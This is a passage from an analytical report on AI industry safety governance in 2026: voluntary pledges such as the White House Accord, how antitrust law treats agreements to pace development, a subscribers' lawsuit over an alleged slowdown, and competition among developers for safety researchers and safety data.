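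As of early December 2026, there is no good reason to think the Authority has opened, despite a claim on one news aggregator that it has. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the original report from September, describes a plan that the companies hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan gives the same dates, so a launch in late 2026 would fit the timetable.

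### The White House Accord and other pledges

Five days after that report, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Two of the signatories, Meta and Nvidia, had just helped to stop the executive order, which suggests that the Accord asks for less. It has four parts:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
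- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord isn't legally binding. According to the National Law Review, it also has no penalties or federal supervision, doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor, and doesn't require anyone to publish an audit. A company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor and keep the report private. The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later.

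Most of this is each company's promise to look after its own models. The main shared elements are the regular meetings and any public trust the industry as a whole gains from the signatures.

The government followed up slowly. As Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports, the administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December its members met the signatories and set dates, which CNA gives as follows:

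| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired the outside auditor and announced a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for their internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance (the companies "will aim" to do this) |

Setting dates is an improvement on only stating intentions, since journalists can now ask in January whether each company has an auditor. It is a little odd that the auditors are due a month before the standards they could use to judge a company. That may be harmless if the auditors help write the standards, but it is less reassuring if each company writes its own to suit the controls it already has.

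Smaller developers have had little part in any of this. The White House met the largest companies in August to discuss frontier models and kept the resulting rulebook private. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), smaller laboratories are unhappy about it.

In November, Canada, France and four other countries signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments hadn't signed, and that nobody had explained how to enforce the declaration.

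Cohere signed alongside OpenAI and Anthropic when governments and smaller companies were also taking part. Two months earlier, its chief executive, Gomez, had called the American developers a cartel. This is only one company, but its decision is consistent with Gomez's claim that he objected to who was writing the rules, not to having them.

On 4 December, King Charles III hosted the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to develop AI in ways that serve people. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation.

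OpenAI and Anthropic have joined or helped to plan all of these arrangements, and Google all but the Paris call. A firm gives up almost nothing by signing a pledge without penalties, unlike a player who bids high for a place in van Huyck's game. Competitors therefore learn little from a fifth signature that they hadn't learned from the first four.

### Rating the three bodies against Ostrom's principles

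Ostrom's eight principles are a reasonable checklist for the Forum, the planned Authority and the Accord. The ratings below are judgments. The Authority's ratings are based on a plan, and the Accord's could change once its first deadlines have passed.

| Principle | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority (planned) | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Mostly: a known list of members, but xAI is outside | Not yet: membership and the meaning of "frontier" are open | Partly: six named companies, but no test for who else should join |
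| Rules that fit | Partly: members share what is cheap to share | Possibly: standards would depend on a model's abilities | Partly: each company designs its own controls |
| A say for users | Good for members, none for others | Good for the three founders, doubtful for the rest | Good for signatories, little for smaller developers |
| Monitoring | Weak: depends on what members report | Promising: outside tests and accredited auditors | Partly: outside auditors, but each company picks its own |
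| Graduated penalties | None known | Not set out | None |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | None known | Not set out | None |
| Freedom to organise | Partly: officials welcome sharing, but competition law is unclear | Partly: the White House wants industry standards but hasn't backed the body | Good: the president signed it |
| Layers | Weak | Undecided: its work may overlap with CAISI's | Partly: team, auditor and board in each company, with a task force above |

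All three do well at giving their own members a say, as one would expect of arrangements designed by leading companies. They do worst on penalties and disputes. Törbel's official fined families that sent too many cows up the mountain, and INPO can make a plant's insurance more expensive. If a signatory of the Accord hires a friendly auditor, or none, the other five have no agreed response beyond complaining in public.

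The lack of a way to settle disputes may be nearly as serious. Safety tests are often hard to interpret, so a company and its auditor could honestly disagree about whether a model is ready. Under the Accord, both opinions would go to a committee of the company's own board, whose members have duties to shareholders who may be waiting for the release.

Monitoring looks better, but Cox and colleagues distinguish between monitoring the users of a resource and monitoring the resource itself. The Accord's auditors would monitor the users, by examining whether a company's controls work as intended. Their audits wouldn't show whether AI as a whole is becoming more dangerous, which depends on what all developers do, including those that have signed nothing. CAISI's tests come closer to measuring this, and so would the Authority's if it ran any.

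The signatories could add a mild penalty without a new law by showing each other their auditors' findings at the regular meetings they have already promised to hold. INPO's president similarly showed the utilities' chief executives every plant's grade. The utilities risked little because most served separate areas. An AI developer would be revealing its weaknesses to competitors, so its executives might agree to share only a grade, without the details.

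## Competition law and safety agreements

If executives of competing AI developers meet to compare their auditors' findings, their lawyers will probably want to attend. Competition law, or antitrust law in the United States, exists to stop competitors from agreeing not to compete. When wheat farmers agree to grow less, customers pay more for bread. Developers that agree to delay better models would also give customers less than competition would have, even if they had an excellent reason.

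### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes any contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" illegal. Read literally, this would ban many ordinary business contracts, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints. Courts decide what is unreasonable in two main ways:

- Some agreements are illegal *per se*, or outright. Once a plaintiff proves that competitors agreed to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, the court doesn't ask whether they meant well or did any harm.
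- Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the damage.

Holland & Knight, a law firm that has analysed pacing agreements, thinks the choice between per se illegality and the rule of reason would decide a case about pacing. Courts normally treat output restrictions as illegal per se, without weighing their effects. But in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court weighed the effects of an output restriction because sports teams can't hold a contest without agreeing on some rules. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* adds that courts may also hesitate to condemn a kind of arrangement they have little experience with. AI developers could fairly say that pacing is new to the courts, but they would have more trouble claiming that nobody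 can sell AI without it.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all enforce the Act, and so can private plaintiffs, who collect three times their losses if they win. A sympathetic administration therefore can't protect an agreement from lawsuits by promising not to sue.

### The engineers who thought competition was dangerous

The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to skimp on their work and leave the public with unsafe structures. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. Congress had chosen competition, so a defendant couldn't justify an agreement by arguing that competition was harmful in its line of work.

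This is awkward for supporters of pacing, because the argument from models of AI racing is much the same as the engineers' argument. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams give up safety because they are competing. That may well be right, but under this decision supporters would have to make the argument to Congress rather than to a judge.

The decision leaves room for safety measures that give customers a better product or help them choose. A shared test that shows buyers which model is safer lets developers compete on safety, as in the earlier example of a trusted rating. Under the decision, it is harder to justify an agreement by its benefits to bystanders, which make up most of the case for pacing.

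Good intentions don't make an agreement on price legal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* gives the example of two developers that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford safety research. A court could rule such an agreement illegal outright.

### Five forms of cooperation, from least to most risky

| Form of cooperation | Likely treatment in court | Main protection |
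|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Low risk if the information is technical | The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity |
| Joint research | Rule of reason | National Cooperative Research and Production Act |
| Common tests | Rule of reason, with closer attention if they shut out competitors | The same Act for some standards bodies, business review letters |
| Release thresholds | Unsettled | Business review letters, or a law that sets the threshold |
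| Pace | May be illegal outright | None without government action |

**Threat information.** In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, their statement focuses on technical information, such as the signature of an attack or a defence against it, and not on prices, output, customers or plans. A warning about a way around safeguards fits that description well. A warning that an unreleased model has a new hacking ability fits it less well, because it also reveals to competitors what is about to go on sale. One developer can tell another that it has suspended an account, but if the two agree not to serve that customer, a court may call it a boycott.

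Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government of their venture and later lose an antitrust suit over it, they pay only the plaintiff's actual losses instead of triple that amount. But the Act generally doesn't cover agreements about what the partners sell or how much other research they do. AI developers could therefore use the Act for a joint alignment laboratory, but not for a promise to do less capability research elsewhere.

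Firms can also use joint research to delay progress. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay those controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. The accusation is economically plausible because cleaner exhaust cost carmakers money, few buyers would pay extra for it, and the pollution harmed outsiders. Much AI safety work likewise costs developers money, adds little that customers would pay extra for, and reduces harm to outsiders.

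**Common tests.** Whoever writes a safety standard can write it to exclude a competitor. In the 1980s, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring faced competition from plastic pipe, which a fire-safety association was about to approve for its model code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approval, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled against one of the steel companies in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

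Since 2004 the National Cooperative Research and Production Act has also protected standards bodies whose procedures are open and balance the interests involved, but not the companies that take part in them. The planned Standards Authority might qualify if other developers had a real say in it, though Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be liable for what they did there.

**Release thresholds.** Two researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, have proposed that a developer should pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Its competitors would then hear of the failure and pause work on similar models until someone had found adequate precautions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* assesses the legal risk of four versions:

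1. Developers promise nothing and pause only under public pressure. The risk is small, because Section 1 requires an agreement.
2. Developers sign a contract to pause. The risk is considerable, and a court might condemn the contract outright.
3. Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause. One company's failed test still stops another's work, but an independent auditor and objective tests would support an argument for the rule of reason.
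4. The law requires the pause. Developers that obey don't violate antitrust law.

The paper also considers a promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that is close to building AGI first. OpenAI can stop competing unilaterally, but it would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it, and the two might then have an agreement to restrict output.

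An agreement on the pace of development, such as a limit on computing power or on the use of AI to build better AI, would be the riskiest under competition law. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down together with a promise to invest jointly in safety while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, but it doesn't assure each developer that the others will hold back, which is what would make an agreement on pace useful.

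Developers may be able to slow down together without an agreement. Courts have held that Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't forbid companies to watch one another and act alike, as long as they haven't agreed to do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sometimes keep a safe pace this way. If independent evaluators published each developer's pace, each could slow down when it saw the others doing so. A plaintiff might still claim that the developers had set up the reporting in order to coordinate, so the arrangement would carry less legal risk if each had its own reasons for admitting evaluators.

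### What guidance companies can get

A company unsure about a plan can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Courts may find such guidance persuasive, as Mondaq notes, but it doesn't bind state enforcers or private plaintiffs.

The two agencies also issued general guidelines in 2000 on how they judged collaborations between competitors. They said they would normally not challenge small collaborations, or research ventures that faced at least three independent competitors. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

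By July 2026 the agencies were working on a new version, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), but they don't appear to have published it by early December. The Justice Department's 3 December memo on AI concerns how prosecutors will judge a company's own controls. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the memo creates no new legal obligations and mentions no safe harbour for competitors that cooperate.

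### Europe

Developers that sell in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements that restrict competition and lists limits on "technical development" as an example. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers that agree on a minimum level of safety should therefore leave each company free to exceed it.

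Article 101 also has a written exception that Section 1 lacks. It allows agreements that promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction goes no further than necessary, and enough competition remains. Safety might count as technical progress, though it would be odd to describe a pause in capabilities that way. Joint research between competitors is automatically exempt if their combined market share is at most 25 percent. The leading AI developers could easily exceed that share.

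European enforcers may also find it easier to prove that companies coordinated. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) that in pricing-algorithm cases the Commission need not show a formal agreement, because concerted behaviour or an exchange of information is enough. If the same applies to AI safety, developers should be careful about discussing release dates even if they promise nothing.

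### The dispute over a waiver

Dario Amodei acknowledged the legal problem in his September essay calling for pacing. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between developers or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start.

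The two may have had different activities in mind. Companies can start admitting embedded evaluators immediately, without an agreement between competitors. Amodei's second step included common limits on development, and he had good reason to want a waiver for those.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a larger request, with AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations wouldn't protect companies that acted on what they discussed, so a waiver for the slowdown itself would have to be broader.

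The headline quotes Ferguson, who said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more receptive. He thought existing law allowed some cooperation on safety, mentioned the 2014 statement, and said any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. The department was reportedly considering new guidance.

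Two former Biden administration officials also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, said that existing laws already dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, said that AI companies didn't need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law didn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Miller agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

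These views are persuasive on threat reports and joint research, but they don't settle whether developers may agree to slow down. If the officials think such an agreement should stay illegal, Amodei was right that it would need a waiver, even if granting one would be a mistake.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The experts could answer that existing principles are enough, or that companies need an exemption or guidance. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One wanted faster business review letters. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier models before release, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

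One expert thought the engineers' case arguably barred agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and feared that accepting safety as an excuse would invite many other excuses. The expert therefore preferred guidance to a statute, because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. But if this reading of the case is right, guidance has limited value for pacing, because an agency can't remove a company's liability to private plaintiffs.

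The canvass is useful for its arguments, but it doesn't measure opinion across the profession. The Chamber chose the experts, quoted them anonymously, and described the balance of opinion in phrases such as "most respondents". Its second option combined an exemption with guidance, so no option clearly suited people who wanted only guidance. Several experts defended "legitimate cooperation" in general without addressing the harder question of slowing down.

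### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Ferguson used "moat-digging" to mean that large developers might use safety rules to keep competitors out. The charge has some basis, because compliance can take a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it, while one with $200 million spends 10 percent. The larger company might support the rule even if it did not improve safety.

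Critics also point to the timing. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, thinks many people in the industry are sincere about safety, but that commercial motives also matter because American developers lack strong protection from cheaper competitors. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that models anyone can download were only a little over four months behind the leading closed ones. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

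China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, made a similar complaint, calling Amodei's plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The complaint had some basis, since Amodei wrote in his essay about keeping America's lead over China.

A slowdown by itself doesn't protect the leading companies from competition. If their competitors are four months behind and keep working, a four-month pause by the leaders uses up the lead. A pause protects the leaders when a rule also holds the followers back, which is presumably why Ferguson objected to the combination of regulation and an exemption. But a pause that doesn't bind the followers stops reducing the risk once they catch up, so a pause that works for safety may have to look like one that protects the leaders from competition.

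Whether such a rule is defensible therefore depends largely on how it is written. A threshold based on a model's dangerous abilities mostly burdens companies at the frontier, and an exemption for small developers relieves them of much of the fixed cost. Hassabis's proposal for a standards body had both features. A rule that charges every developer the same large fee, or lets incumbents decide who has passed, is much harder to defend.

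### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in Northern California. The four want to represent other paying subscribers across the country.

The plaintiffs allege that Amodei proposed a slowdown, that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they also say the coordination began in July, when the leading developers signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

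The plaintiffs accept that safety may require slower development, but they object to companies arranging a slowdown privately, which they call a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. This matches the law, under which competitors may generally lobby together for a restriction that they couldn't lawfully agree on among themselves.

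The theory isn't absurd. In the model of Amir and colleagues, two firms can earn more if both avoid research, so a slowdown could raise profits even if it did nothing for safety. Suetens's players, who colluded more on price when they had research contracts, suggest another reason for concern. But the suit has weak points:

- **The agreement.** Public support for an idea isn't a promise to carry it out. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, and not merely similar behaviour. The posts help the plaintiffs, but none sets a date or a limit.
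- **The slowdown.** OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own models, and Google announced a new flagship model within two weeks of the suit.
- **The harm.** Subscribers must show that they lost something, and it is difficult to value a model that nobody released. In another case, a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes both cases.

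Even a weak suit can discourage cooperation. Suppose 40 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a year-long slowdown cost each of them 5 percent of what they paid that year. Their losses come to $480 million, which the law triples to $1.44 billion. A 5 percent chance of losing such a case has an expected cost of $72 million before legal fees, about seven times what the AI Safety Fund started with.

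The case was still at an early stage in late autumn. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its part to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed. The judge refused to separate the company from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December on whether the companies broke the law.

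In November four non-profit groups sued the same four companies and Meta for the opposite reason. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the groups want a California court to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models, on the grounds that they endanger the public. The companies could obey a court-ordered pause without making an agreement with one another.

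## Competition for researchers and data

Even if competition law permitted every kind of joint safety work, developers would still need researchers to do it. A published test is a public good, but the time of the researcher who wrote it is a private good, and the researcher could often spend it making models more capable instead. The data behind the test are easier to share than the researcher's time, but a competitor may learn from them how a product works and what customers do with it.

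### What researchers cost

In 2025 Meta was reportedly offering leading researchers up to $100 million to join its new superintelligence laboratory. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) recounts in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that Sam Altman and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, both said the offers were real, while a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size. OpenAI's financial records, which the Wall Street Journal examined, are firmer evidence. Wilkins reports in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out How Much* that OpenAI's 4,000 employees received stock worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025. At that rate, the AI Safety Fund's first $10 million would cover one year of stock for fewer than seven employees.

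The highest offers may be defensive, because a company bids according to what it would lose if a competitor hired the same person. Suppose a researcher would add $3 million to the profits of whichever of two developers employs her, and would cost the other $2 million in lost sales. Each would pay up to $5 million for her, although she adds only $1 million to their combined profits. If she instead published all her work and both developers could use it equally well, neither would gain by being the one that employs her, so each would prefer that the other pay her. Developers therefore pay most for researchers whose knowledge they can keep to themselves.

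Developers seem to compete for safety researchers. In TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars*, a technology executive says they are among the most aggressively recruited AI specialists. That is one person's impression, but it makes sense if much of what safety researchers know also improves the product. Some can work on either safety or capabilities. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) describes how Lilian Weng, who once led OpenAI's work on safety systems, left the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in July 2026. Two days later, reports said she was returning to OpenAI to run research on recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI.

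Researchers also change jobs often. By one count that 宁 cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 percent, and its researchers had a median tenure of 0.8 years. That short tenure is mostly a result of the growth. If a staff of 100 becomes 250 within a year, at least 150 are new, so the median would be under a year even if nobody had left.

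### How few people work on safety

Early in 2026 Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people who work full time on AI safety. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, it found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined, about 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but wouldn't give their own figures. Anthropic, where Glass.ai found 119 people, said that all its key teams work on safety, which outsiders can't check. The company had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, according to its share prospectus, cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Even twice the 119 safety staff would be under 5 percent of that total.

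According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic said that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July 2026. One week at one company is weak evidence, and some safety work needs little computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to safety research under a new team, but it dissolved the team within a year.

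Published research is a less useful measure. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had an AI model sort the titles of 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. The share of safety research was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, but a reader pointed out that the count had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work. Developers also keep most research on the capabilities of their leading models private, so what they publish can't show how they divide their effort.

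### Staffing a joint laboratory

If a joint safety laboratory hired 100 of the 373 people that Glass.ai found, it would take more than a quarter of them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what they were doing before. If four developers each have 25 people building much the same tests, and a joint laboratory can do the work with 40, the other 60 can do something else. If the four teams had been working on different problems, moving 40 people to the joint laboratory would save little and interrupt their existing work.

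Each developer also has reason to keep its best people in-house, as some firms did in earlier joint projects. The other arrangements of 2026 (the embedded evaluators, the auditors under the White House Accord, CAISI and the planned Standards Authority) need similar people and would all recruit from a pool that developers already find too small.

The pool of researchers can grow, but individual developers have little reason to pay for training new ones. Suppose it costs $200,000 to train a newcomer and half of the trainees soon leave for a competitor. The developer then pays $400,000 for each one it keeps, while the competitor pays nothing to train the others. Developers have also been hiring the people who would otherwise train newcomers. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken more than 80 professors from American universities over the past few years, according to a count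 by The Atlantic cited in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026). Fellowships and university posts may therefore be a better use of shared money than a laboratory that hires established researchers.

### Methods that leave with their authors

Staff who change jobs also spread knowledge between companies, whether or not the companies agree to it. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, used this to explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology district outside Boston. Much of what makes an innovation work is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through experience and can't fully write down, so it spreads best when they change jobs.

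Every firm would like to hire people who bring such knowledge and to keep its own people. If all of them hold on to their staff, less knowledge spreads and the whole district suffers. Gilson saw this as a collective action problem that California had solved by accident. Since the 1870s, the state has refused to enforce non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. Massachusetts enforced them. A firm in Silicon Valley couldn't hold back its own staff while hiring everyone else's, so firms didn't have to negotiate a solution among themselves.

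The evidence for this is suggestive. AnnaLee Saxenian, whose research Gilson drew on, had attributed the difference to business culture, and a comparison of two districts can't easily separate culture from law. The San Francisco Fed (2002) considered the legal explanation plausible and noted that job-hopping may help the region innovate even when it hurts individual firms. Cato Institute's *Should Noncompetes Be Enforced* cites a finding that men in California's computer industry are 56 percent more likely to change jobs in a given month than the average Californian, but the law covers both groups, so it can't explain the gap.

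AI training depends heavily on tacit knowledge. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that companies in China hire researchers for their "recipes", such as how to mix the training data and which methods failed. One recruiter thinks only about 200 people in the country could lead a large training run. Some candidates describe their current team's methods in job interviews. Safety methods probably spread the same way, since a paper on training a model to refuse dangerous requests won't include every failed attempt.

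As a source of shared safety, this has several weaknesses:

- **Direction.** Knowledge goes to whoever hires, which may not be the developer that needs it most. 钟 cites an estimate by SignalFire, which analyses hiring data, that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to join Anthropic as the reverse. Concentrating talent may help with a breakthrough, where the best effort counts, but it does little for the weakest link.
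- **Content.** The same people carry methods for making models more capable, so a careless developer that hires them may speed up more than it becomes safer.
- **Incentives.** Gilson warned that firms may invest less in new ideas if they can't keep them. A developer that expects its safety team to leave has less reason to build one.

Departing staff must also respect trade secrets. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court may keep someone from taking a job because they could hardly avoid using a former employer's secrets. Gilson worried about this doctrine because, if courts applied it widely, it would in effect restore non-compete clauses.

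People who share methods while still employed depend on their employer's consent. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni had been doing "cross-company work" on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and that the three said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni thought the company was implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

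Outsiders can't tell who is right. But researchers at any developer might now hesitate to discuss a safety problem with peers at another, because their employer may later treat what they said as a trade secret.

### Agreements not to hire

Developers could keep their staff more cheaply if they agreed not to recruit from one another. Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar made such agreements in pairs. Apple and Pixar executives, for example, agreed in April 2007 not to cold call each other's employees. Google listed Intel in its hiring manual as a company its recruiters couldn't call, according to eWeek's *Google, Apple, Others Lift No Poaching Ban*.

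The Justice Department (2010) concluded that these agreements had removed an important form of competition and harmed employees. In its complaint, the department called them illegal per se. The settlement forbids any agreement that prevents the companies from competing for staff, as Mondaq's *Antitrust Division Challenges Corporate Employee Non Solicitation Hiring Practices* explains. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and Google said there was no evidence that its policy had affected wages. Employees sued, and four of the companies later paid $415 million.

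If AI developers argued that bidding wars use up money they could spend on safety, they would be making much the same argument that the Supreme Court rejected from the engineers. A ban on hiring each other's researchers would probably be bad for safety as well. It would stop methods from spreading between firms in the way Gilson described, and lower pay would draw fewer people into the field.

The 2010 settlement allowed no-poaching promises that a genuine joint project needs, provided they cover only the staff involved and have an end date. Developers with a joint safety laboratory could therefore probably promise not to poach each other's staff who work there, which might persuade some developers to lend better researchers.

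### What safety data reveal

Developers also hold data that would help others make their models safer. Each kind reveals something about the product.

| Data | What they contain | What a competitor could learn | Main obstacles to sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse logs | Suspicious conversations, account details and what the company did about them | What customers use the product for, and which attacks get past its safeguards | Users' privacy and contracts with business customers |
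| Incident records | What the model did, which tools it had and which safeguard failed | Abilities of unreleased models and the layout of internal systems | Trade secrets, security and possible lawsuits |
| Test sets | Tasks, correct answers and rules for scoring | Which abilities the developer is working on or worried about | Leaks that let models learn the answers |

Misuse logs consist largely of what people typed to chatbots, which can include details about their health, marriages and employers. European privacy law requires a company to have a legal basis for sharing personal data with another company, and restricts the use of data for purposes other than the original one. A developer can remove names, but then the recipient can't tell whether someone the developer suspended has opened an account with it. Sharing only the pattern of an attack avoids much of this problem, but gives the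 recipient less data for training its own safeguards.

Merely keeping conversation logs may deter customers. thezvi mentions data retention problems with Anthropic's model Fable when discussing the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that deletes conversations quickly to please customers has less evidence when it looks for misuse.

In the United States, information is a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. A developer gives up that protection by publishing an incident record but can keep it by sharing the record under a confidentiality agreement. Developers therefore have a legal reason to prefer small clubs to publication, even when a published record would help more people.

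Sharing a test set makes its answers more likely to leak. New models may then learn them in training and pass without having the quality that the test measures. Suppose each company that holds a test set has an independent 5 percent chance of leaking it in a given year. The set has a 95 percent chance of staying secret for the year with one holder, 77 percent with five and 54 percent with twelve. Each new member therefore lowers the set's expected value to the others, as in Buchanan's clubs, even if it isn't a competitor. A neutral tester could avoid this by keeping the questions to itself and giving developers only their scores.

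### How much developers disclose

Researchers measure what developers tell the public, though outsiders cannot measure how much safety data developers exchange privately. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual study, uses 100 indicators to rate how open companies are about how they build and monitor their models and what people use them for. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data and computing power.

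Some of this fall comes from changes in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, for a total of 13. The new companies can't account for the whole fall, because if the other nine had still averaged 58, the four would have had to score zero to bring the average down to 40. Meta, which was in both editions, fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. But the published averages don't separate the effect of stricter indicators from that of companies disclosing less.

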